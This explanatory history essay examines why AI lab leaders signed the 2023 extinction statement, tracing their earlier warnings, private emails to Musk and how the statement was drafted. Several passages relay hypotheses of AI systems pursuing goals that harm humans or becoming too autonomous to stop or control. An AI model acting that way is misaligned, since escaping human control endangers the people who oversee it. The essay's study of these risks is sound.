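# Why AI lab leaders began warning of human extinction together in 2023

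## What happened in 2023, and what needs explaining?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. All three ran companies that were competing to build the technology.

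Companies like these are called frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models of their time. DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Hassabis co-founded it in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. Altman and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015. In his 2026 lawsuit testimony against the company, Musk said that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", Fortune (2026) reported. PC Gamer identified Hassabis as one of the largest themes in the emails and texts from that case. Amodei worked at OpenAI until late 2020, then started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. He wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). The Greek newspaper To Vima adds that the founders had also fought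 over power and credit.

AI labs competed most openly in the same spring that their leaders issued the warnings. On 20 April 2023, Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In a memo that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis told his staff that the merger would get them to the future they wanted "faster" and that the work called for "greater speed". The extinction statement came out forty days later with his signature.

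### The terms

Extinction risk means the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a world where people survive but never again control their own future. In 2023 reporters and politicians used the two terms interchangeably. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, wrote of an "existential threat to humanity" in his first line, although the CAIS sentence mentions only "extinction". Six days before the CAIS statement, the heads of all three labs met Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. Their joint text, published as the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), used the phrase "existential threats". The exact word matters in judging what a leader had committed himself to, because a person can accept that AI poses an existential risk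 and doubt that it could cause extinction.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people at almost any mental task. Definitions vary. OpenAI, in its charter, means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a test of jobs more than of minds. The charter dates from 2018, and in it the company already worried about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". (Altman published new principles in 2026 with less stress on AGI, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported.)

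A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or something stronger will arrive. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, told CBS in March 2023 that his had shortened. Until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now he thought it might take 20 or less (quoted in Prakash, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*). A short timeline does not imply a high estimate of extinction risk, since someone may expect AGI in five years and expect it to go well.

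### The year in dates

The sequence began in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It soon set records for the speed of its growth, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). By March 2023 OpenAI had released a more powerful model, GPT-4, and Fortune (2023) described that month's open letter as a response to it. In this "pause letter", *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and its co-signers asked every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's page is dated 22 March. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and Mila's founder, signed on 29 March.

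Governments became involved from May. The White House (2023) lists Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google as participants in that month's meeting with President Biden and Vice President Harris. It does not list Hassabis, although Roose says he attended. Two volumes of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) contain the transcripts of the two Senate hearings with lab leaders, held on 16 May and 25 July.

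Four days before the July hearing, the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. Fortune reported the announcement in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023), and the White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the text published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not mention extinction.

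| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | HISTORY.com |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Fortune |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter | Future of Life Institute |
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges its Brain team with DeepMind, under Hassabis | Google DeepMind |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton explains in the *New York Times* why he is leaving Google | Prakash |
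| 4 May 2023 | Altman and Amodei, with the heads of Google and Microsoft, meet Harris at the White House | White House |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 24 May 2023 | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei meet Sunak | UK Government |
| 30 May 2023 | CAIS publishes the extinction statement, with all three among the signatories | Center for AI Safety |
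| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | White House |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei testifies to the same Senate subcommittee | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at the AI Safety Summit and agree on the Bletchley Declaration | UK Government |

### The puzzle

Chief executives normally promote their products. When a product might hurt people, they tend to let others say so, because regulators and opposing lawyers can use any admission against them. Yet here three of them endorsed the same statement that their line of work might kill everyone, while, in Roose's phrase, "furiously racing to build faster than their competitors". The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

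Altman and Hassabis did not sign the March letter calling for a pause, but they signed the extinction statement about ten weeks later. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, though it does omit the pause. GPT-4 was already out when the first letter appeared, so its release alone cannot explain why the two men signed only the second, unless they needed time to take in what they had built.

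The other comparison is with Meta, which also builds large AI models. None of its leaders signed in May, and CAIS said so in its press release. Yet Meta joined the voluntary commitments in July. Its leaders were willing to promise the White House some safety work but unwilling to talk about extinction. An explanation that covers the three signatories is incomplete unless it also accounts for Meta.

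### Four explanations

Perhaps the lab leaders were responding to common information, meaning evidence that reaches several people at once and moves their views the same way. The obvious candidates are the abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If this account is right, private beliefs changed first and speech followed. Over the winter and spring, people should have begun to expect advanced AI sooner, and said so in private as well as in interviews, whether or not they had an AI company to promote. Hinton fits this account well. It fits poorly with any leader who was already saying much the same years before, and it does not easily explain why Meta did not join the warnings, since its researchers could try GPT-4 like everyone else.

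Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gave a different account, telling Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Signing together gave them safety in numbers, because a statement is less risky to make when respected peers make it too. An executive who brings up extinction alone risks looking like a crank, but he risks much less as one of more than 350 signatories, with Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS acknowledged that such concerns can be hard to voice. It said the statement was meant partly to create "common knowledge", meaning that people know others are worried and know that the others know it too. The economist Timur Kuran calls the silence before such a moment preference falsification, which is hiding one's real view for fear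 of the consequences of stating it.

If safety in numbers explains the warnings, leaders were already worried and spoke up once their peers did. Their emails, essays or company documents from before 2023 should then mention the worry, and more cautious leaders should have spoken after bolder ones. This differs from herding, which means copying peers regardless of one's own evidence. A leader who was only herding would not necessarily have left any record of earlier concern.

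A third explanation, which cynics offered the same day, is that the warnings served the firms' own interests. Meyer thought the lack of detail had helped to draw in Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because the sentence "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" and commits nobody to anything. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Altman had supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, and an established company can usually bear the cost of a licence more easily than a newcomer can. If self-interest drove the warnings, firms in different positions should talk differently at the same moment, and a firm should change its tone when its position changes. Meta's silence would then support the explanation, provided that Meta's interests really did differ. But the explanation can be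 made to fit anything after the fact, since a warning that impresses investors counts as self-interest and so does a silence that reassures them. It can be tested only if someone says in advance which change of circumstances should produce which change of tone.

The fourth explanation, organised timing, is that the dates match because organisers chose them. CAIS picked 30 May. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, invited the witnesses for 16 May and 25 July, and Sunak's office and the White House arranged their own meetings. If this explanation is right, warnings should cluster around invitations and thin out between them, whatever the speakers believed. It almost fully explains why three signatures became public on the same day, but not why the men agreed to sign or why so many organisers were busy in one spring. Senator Josh Hawley offered an answer to that last question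 at the May hearing, saying they could not have held it a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

His remark also suggests how the explanations could all be true. ChatGPT may have changed the minds of senators and reporters more than those of the people who built such systems, and the senators and reporters then gave the builders an occasion to speak. A chief executive might have worried for years, found GPT-4 better than he expected, received a request from CAIS, looked at who else had signed, and judged that a one-sentence statement with no demands would not harm his company. All four explanations would apply to him, and the question is how much each one influenced his decision.

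To interpret the evidence, we need to separate what leaders believed, what they said, and when they said it. Common information is mainly an explanation of belief, while safety in numbers and shared interest concern the decision to speak, and organised timing concerns the date. Leaders who signed the extinction statement were willing to call the risk a global priority in public, but they may have put the chance at one per cent or at fifty. The publication date does not show when they made up their minds, because CAIS gathered names beforehand.

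Hinton's case shows that the three can happen at different times. He had already shortened his timeline by March, when he spoke to CBS, but he did not sign the pause letter. He left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the *New York Times* published its interview with him on 1 May. His full public warning came at least a month after he changed his mind, and its date depended on when he quit his job.

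## When did each lab leader first warn of extinction?

Hinton changed his mind around the time GPT-4 appeared. Most of the lab leaders had formed their views much earlier, and two had published warnings of human extinction: Shane Legg of DeepMind in 2011 and Sam Altman in 2015.

### Legg and Hassabis

Legg founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman and became its chief scientist. In 2011 he answered emailed questions for LessWrong, a blogging site whose readers were already debating the dangers of AI. The interviewer was writing to experts to find out how seriously academics took the subject. He asked by what years Legg saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no war or disaster prevented it, and Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

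The interviewer then asked how likely human extinction was if somebody built such a machine badly. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate. That range assumes the AI is badly made, so it is not his overall forecast. He was firmer in ranking AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

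Legg thought people paid too little attention to the danger, but he also saw a problem with more attention, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He said serious study of AI's risks would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI within their lifetimes.

In a 2023 profile, TIME reported that Legg still forecast human-level AI for 2028, a date he had first reached more than two decades earlier after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hinton and Bengio used to think him "pretty crazy", Legg said, and now both expected human-level AI in five to 20 years. He also described how he would bring up AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told the magazine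 that her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. Legg sounded fairly hopeful about the danger, giving a 70% chance that researchers would know by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its makers intend.

Legg therefore cannot have learned from ChatGPT that AI was dangerous or coming soon. His story supports one premise of the safety-in-numbers explanation, that anyone who talked like this risked looking like a crank. It is less clear that the risk kept him quiet, since he gave his figures openly within about a year of founding a company, though on a site where few readers would have ridiculed him.

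Hassabis was more guarded. Some evidence of his early views comes from Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the 2013 trip to London that ended in Google buying DeepMind. In TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, published in January 2023, Eustace recalled that from their first conversation, Hassabis wanted to understand the technology's long-term effects on society before anyone had invented it. But Eustace was remembering a meeting from ten years earlier, and his phrase, "long-term societal implications", covers a great deal besides extinction. The terms of the sale are slightly better evidence. Hassabis turned down a larger offer from Facebook, and he told TIME that one reason was Google's willingness to accept DeepMind's ethical red lines. But the red lines that DeepMind has published concern surveillance and weapons. They suggest he worried about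 what people would do with AI, and he could have drawn them without ever thinking that AI might kill everyone.

The same article carried the warning for which Hassabis became known that winter. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, reversing an old Facebook motto. He added that many people in the field were like experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Billy Perrigo, who conducted the interview, later dated it to November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*). But people who read the article in January would have taken Hassabis's words as a reaction to ChatGPT, because it described the chatbot's success and then said that he was speaking out in "this uncertain climate".

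Hassabis also warned of something less than extinction. In TIME's paraphrase, AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage human civilization. Such damage would leave survivors, and it would count as an existential risk only if they could never repair it. The interview can also be read as commercially motivated, since he was asking competitors to slow down while DeepMind's own chatbot, Sparrow, was not yet ready for outside testers. Yet earlier in 2022 DeepMind itself had published Chinchilla, research that explained how to get more capable models from the same amount of computing power. Its internal ethics board first discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous firms. DeepMind went ahead partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know".

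Eleven months after the interview he was still using the Facebook line. Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023) reports a talk he gave in Toronto in October, at which he said that people should approach AI with the scientific method and not by "moving fast and breaking things". He also complained that the hype was "a little bit out of control". Before the talk he had told the Guardian that people should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and he called for an international body like the UN's climate panel. That is a milder comparison than the one he had signed in May, with pandemics and nuclear war, and the climate panel assesses evidence without any power to stop anybody. (The forum's write-up also has him signing the pause letter in March, which he did not do. It may have confused that letter with the extinction statement.)

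Neither TIME's article nor the forum's account of the talk reports Hassabis using the word "extinction". He endorsed the word in May 2023, when he signed the CAIS statement along with several hundred others. He fits the safety-in-numbers explanation best of all the lab leaders.

Suleyman, the third founder, was more dismissive of existential risk, even after years of working with Legg. He told a London audience in 2015 that talk of it distracted people from more immediate ethical problems, and he made much the same argument to MIT Technology Review in September 2023, when he was running the AI start-up Inflection.

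### Altman

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1* that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies.

Altman meant this literally. He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe". He ranked AI first because the destruction it caused could be that complete. The word "probably" qualified this ranking. He did not say that extinction was probable or give a figure for its likelihood.

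Altman argued that a machine could kill people without hating them, because it might be pursuing some other goal and most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands, when we bear the bacteria no ill will but do not want them in the way. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways that nobody predicted. He also suggested that we might see no aliens because every intelligent species eventually builds a machine intelligence that wipes it out. He gave no date and thought it hard to have strong opinions on whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred. But he criticised people who agreed that such a machine would be very dangerous and then dismissed it as impossible or remote, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

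Altman had planned to write only the sequel, on what to do about the threat, but after showing drafts to a few people he realised that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. In the sequel he asked governments to regulate the technology, though people have accused him of supporting regulation only once he had a market to protect. At the end he thanked those who had read drafts of both posts, especially Dario Amodei. Two of the three chief executives who signed the 2023 statement were therefore discussing the end of humanity with each other before either of them had a lab, so their agreement in 2023 should not count as two independent judgments.

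A few months later, Altman told an audience at an Airbnb technology conference that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Galef (2015) reported the remark for the Future of Life Institute in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*. She also reported Altman saying that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, which she calculated was roughly 10,000 times the size of the institute's own grant programme. Altman had also just invested in a company that did such research.

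People quote the first remark more than anything else Altman said before 2023. It is a joke and shouldn't be read as a probability estimate, and the blog post is much better evidence of what he thought. But the joke does show that in 2015 the head of a prominent investment firm could tell a room of technology people that AI would end the world and suffer no obvious harm for it.

In 2023 Altman said less alarming things to many more people. At an event for venture capitalists in January, he described a wonderful best case and a worst case of "lights out for all of us". In February, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks were imaginary, but said the company would operate as if they were existential. On 22 May, eight days before the extinction statement, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever cited existential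 risk as a reason for an international agency to inspect the most powerful systems.

He had once put extinction at the top of his list of threats, but now he placed it at the bad end of a range of outcomes. If GPT-4 had given him new reasons for fear, his language would probably have become stronger. But a chief executive with customers and investors has many reasons to tone down his language, so the softer wording does not prove that he was less afraid.

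### The emails to Musk

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made much of the founders' private correspondence public. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the emails are still the best evidence of what the founders said about the danger in private.

On 25 May 2015, three months after his blog post, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He said that since AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and added that they would of course "aggressively support all regulation".

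That email largely explains how a person can think a technology might end humanity and then start a company to build it. Someone who believes that nobody can prevent the technology only has to decide who should have it, not whether it should exist. The argument is also very convenient for anyone who wants to build the technology, and its premise is hard to test because each person who acts on it makes the technology a little harder to prevent.

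Over the following months Altman's plans for the lab became fairly specific about safety, according to the exhibits Field describes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In June Altman called safety "a first-class requirement". In October he suggested that he and Musk form a Safety Board, which would act as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. These proposals are stronger evidence of concern than the June statement, because they would have limited what the lab could release if the founders had kept to them.

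In the June email, Altman also addressed an open letter in favour of AI regulation that he and Musk had been discussing. He thought it best to release the letter once the lab was under way, and he was happy to leave Musk's name off. He suspected more people would be willing to back the letter once it was out. So eight years before CAIS collected its signatures, Altman was already thinking about when to issue a warning and how much easier it would be for others to join an existing one.

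These emails are imperfect evidence of what Altman believed, because he was writing to Musk, a rich man whose fears about AI were publicly known. Musk had told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In a November 2015 email, which Field quotes, Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the "biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief". A month earlier, Altman had asked him for an initial commitment of $100 million and another $30 million over five years, so Altman had good reason to sound worried about AI. Altman's partners also had doubts about his motives. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" But Altman's blog post predates the first of these requests for money,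 so he did not invent the worry to support them.

Much of the fear in the correspondence is about other people. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create one, and feared that Musk might too. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A permanent dictatorship would be an existential risk, but it would not be the same as human extinction.

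In January 2016 Sutskever explained to Musk and the others why OpenAI would have to become less open as it got closer to building AI. If a machine could improve itself very fast, and a safe one was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. Two years later Brockman warned of extinction more bluntly: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end.

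Brockman wrote this while listing ways for OpenAI to keep the "moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". One of those ways was to do more work on safety. He may well have been both frightened and calculating. Nearly five years before ChatGPT, OpenAI's leaders had already noticed that worrying about extinction was good for the company's reputation, so it is very hard to tell which of their later warnings were sincere and which were useful to the company.

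Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, so his correspondence reveals little about what Altman thought while OpenAI was building GPT-3 and GPT-4. It does help explain Meta's silence in May 2023, which looked odd when other companies had signed. In April 2016 a journalist asked Musk's office for comment, writing that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" and thought such dangers much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. Zuckerberg had disagreed in public with the people who went on to sign, and there is no sign that he had changed his mind by 2023.

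### Amodei

Unlike Legg, Amodei came to take advanced AI seriously only gradually. He told Patel in a 2023 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that in about 2005 he had read Kurzweil and some of the early writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. At the time it all looked "far away" to him. In 2012 AlexNet, a program that recognised images far better than its rivals, persuaded him that neural networks were starting to work. He joined the Chinese company Baidu to build speech recognition, where he tried the simplest experiments he could think of: adding layers to the network, training it for longer and using more data. The results kept improving in a regular way.

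At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same thing happen with video games and robotics, and then GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, convinced him that predicting the next word was a route to nearly everything else. He concluded that AI would keep improving as long as people gave it more data and computing power.

That belief explains why he expected powerful AI. He also told Patel why this worried him. A model that learns to predict text learns facts about the world, but nothing in that process determines what it should value, so good values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale". Each new model will therefore be more capable than the last, but not necessarily better disposed towards people.

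Amodei's early publications are calmer than Altman's blog. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with five colleagues, is about accidents and was meant for machine-learning researchers. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody thought to tell it not to. The paper mentions more extreme scenarios about superintelligence but says that accidents can be discussed productively without them. Amodei plainly knew those scenarios well, since he had helped Altman with his drafts the year before. Perhaps he did not believe them, or perhaps he judged that his colleagues would take a paper about everyday accidents more seriously, which would make the paper a small case of preference falsification.

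Anthropic wrote somewhat more openly about the risk in March 2023, about a week before OpenAI released GPT-4. It said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless, and that the consequences could be catastrophic.

Amodei began to give numbers in the summer. On 10 July, at a Fortune conference for executives in Utah, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked him about existential risk. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports his answer. Amodei said that bias and misinformation were already here, and that in a couple of years people would be able to do "very bad things" with models that were good at biology and engineering. Later still, he said, models that acted on their own might become hard to stop or control, with existential risk as the extreme case. He told the audience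 not to "freak out" about it, because it was not going to happen tomorrow. When Kahn asked whether he was an optimist, Amodei said that things would probably go really well but that there was a "maybe 10% or 20%" risk of their going wrong.

By October, Amodei's range had become 10% to 25%, and his wording had also changed. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes him on the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Two years later, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

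He was describing a different event each time, though reporters tend to treat such figures as a series. Things could "go wrong" in many ways that leave nearly everyone alive. A catastrophe on the scale of civilization includes extinction, but also disasters that most people would survive. His estimate for extinction alone must therefore be lower than any of the numbers he gave, and he did not say how much lower. The apparent rise between July and October is too small, and the two descriptions too different, to show that he had become more afraid.

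### Earlier joint statements

The lab leaders had also signed warnings together before. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI safe and beneficial. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Musk signed it, as did Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. The letter discussed reaping AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". It did not mention extinction, so LeCun and Legg could both sign it comfortably despite their different views of that risk.

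Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where the participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. One is that people should plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever signed the list. Signing it was a stronger commitment than signing the letter, but a person might sign because they supported the other 22 principles, and the one about existential risk does not specify how large that risk is.

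These two texts are hard to reconcile with a simple safety-in-numbers explanation. Hassabis signed alongside respected peers in 2015 and again in 2017, but both texts were much weaker than the sentence he signed in 2023. Perhaps the number of peers matters less than what they are prepared to say. Before 2023, no group of eminent people had been asked to sign a statement consisting only of a sentence with the word "extinction" in it.

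### What changed in 2023

| Person | Earliest public warning found | First warning found in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011, LessWrong: extinction "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" if people build AI badly | TIME profile: human-level AI by 2028 as before, and a 70% chance of making it safe by then |
| Musk | October 2014, MIT: "we are summoning the demon" | March, the pause letter |
| Hassabis | January 2015, joint letter: "potential pitfalls" | January, TIME: tools that could deeply damage civilization (said in November 2022) |
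| Altman | February 2015, *Machine intelligence, part 1*: "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | January, investors' event: "lights out for all of us" |
| Amodei | 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: accidents | March, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*: possible catastrophe |

The first warnings are spread over five years. The clearest change in the record is that four of the five men, or their companies, issued a warning between January and March 2023, before Hinton left Google and before any senator had invited a witness. Altman had spoken about the end of humanity at least twice in the first half of 2015, so it is doubtful that he did so more often in 2023, but it was new for the others to do so in the same months.

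Their audiences had changed even more. In 2011 and 2015, Legg and Altman were addressing people who already liked to argue about technology. By 2023, they and their rivals were talking to TIME's readers, company executives and soon Congress. Some of the apparent increase in warnings came from people asking about the risk more often. Kahn raised existential risk with Amodei, whereas nobody at a business conference in 2015 was likely to ask a chief executive for his odds of catastrophe.

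The lab leaders' joint statements grew more alarming as the individual language of Altman and Legg softened. The joint texts went from mentioning "pitfalls" in 2015 to including one principle on the risk among 23 in 2017, and then to a single sentence about extinction in 2023. That sentence was the most alarming statement Hassabis endorsed that year, and he signed it with others. Altman had written his own most alarming words on the subject alone, on his blog in 2015, and Legg had grown more hopeful about solving the problem.

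New evidence therefore cannot explain why Altman and Legg believed that AI might kill everyone, and the groundwork for Amodei's belief was in place by about 2018. New evidence might still have persuaded them that the danger was closer. Legg's predicted date did not change, but Altman had allowed for anything from ten years to a hundred, so GPT-4 could have changed his estimate considerably.

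## How was the one-sentence statement written and signed?

The idea for the extinction statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was then an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, and not from any of the lab leaders. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" it, and in 2026 he said the same to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* On the day of the release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tweeted that Krueger had first proposed the statement, according to the CNN report that WRAL TechWire ran. But a week later, CAIS said in its newsletter that it had written the statement itself. Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed a joint statement and CAIS chose the wording, but it is unclear how much of the final sentence was his.

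### From proposal to release

Krueger had been worried about AI for more than ten years. In 2012 he watched Hinton's online lectures on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind nearly all modern AI, and concluded that it might produce superintelligent machines within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Bengio, hoping to hear that the experts had good reasons to be calm, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". Hinton and Bengio later headed his list of signatories.

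On 20 April 2023, Krueger (2023) asked in *Facing AI extinction*, an article in New Scientist, why more experts were not speaking up. He began by describing how the White House press secretary could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. CAIS published the statement less than six weeks after the article appeared. Krueger may already have been collecting names when he wrote it, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how long the work took.

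CAIS was small for the job, with more than a dozen employees. Hendrycks had founded it after finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, which also gives the staff size. Outsiders helped too, including Jan Brauner, who worked on gathering signatures, according to Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter (*AI #14: A Very Good Sentence*, 2023). Roose reported that the organisers first showed the text to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton. It then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed it.

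The dates on which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed are unknown, as are the other signatories' names each had seen by then. Roose's account suggests that the labs received the text after Hinton did. It does not establish whether Hinton had already signed, whether anyone told the chief executives that he had, or whether they signed before or after their own staff. The three men could have discussed the statement on 24 May, when they met Sunak together, but there is no evidence that they did.

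The published list seems to be ordered by eminence rather than by when people signed, with Hinton and Bengio first, followed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Two signatories now appear as co-founders of xAI, which Musk launched only in July 2023, so the Center for AI Safety has also edited the page since the statement's release.

This gap in the record makes it hard to claim that one leader followed another. Altman took a bigger risk than the finished list suggests if he was the first chief executive to sign, and very little if he was the last. CAIS lowered the risk for all of them by collecting the names privately and publishing them together, so even the first to agree would not have to appear in public alone. He would still have had to trust CAIS to find the others.

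The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its press release. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that somebody had shared the institute's own recent letter on social media too early, and that people had maliciously added false names before the institute was ready to publish it. A forged signature would have done CAIS even more damage, because it was relying on its signatories to make a very short text newsworthy.

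CAIS published the sentence on Tuesday 30 May with more than 350 signatures. Most of the signatories were university professors; Haydn Belfield, whom Mowshowitz quotes, counted over 250. The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia, and included the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The lab leaders got the headlines, but they were only a handful of those who signed.

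DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers had timed the release to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians expected to discuss AI regulation. Neither CAIS's press release nor other news reports from that day mention the meeting, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Sunak responded that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Krueger told Mattila in 2026 that he had hoped for more of a reaction from governments.

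### The wording

The statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..."

Hendrycks gave several reasons for keeping the statement short. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about which dangers were most likely or what to do about them. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a list like that dilutes the message. Meyer reported that Hendrycks told Fortune "people might object to small details" in a longer text. He left policy out on purpose and hoped the statement would lead other people to think about it.

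George McGowan, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that such a statement can only be as strong as the essential signatory with the lowest estimate of the risk will accept. If CAIS needed Hassabis's signature, for example, and he thought extinction very unlikely, CAIS could not write that it was likely.

The word "mitigating" helped CAIS get around the problem. The economist Garett Jones called it "a very careful word", since halving a small risk also mitigates it. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, replied that this was the point, because people can think extinction worth preventing without thinking it probable. That is a sound argument for policy, but it also makes the list of names a poor measure of how frightened the signatories were.

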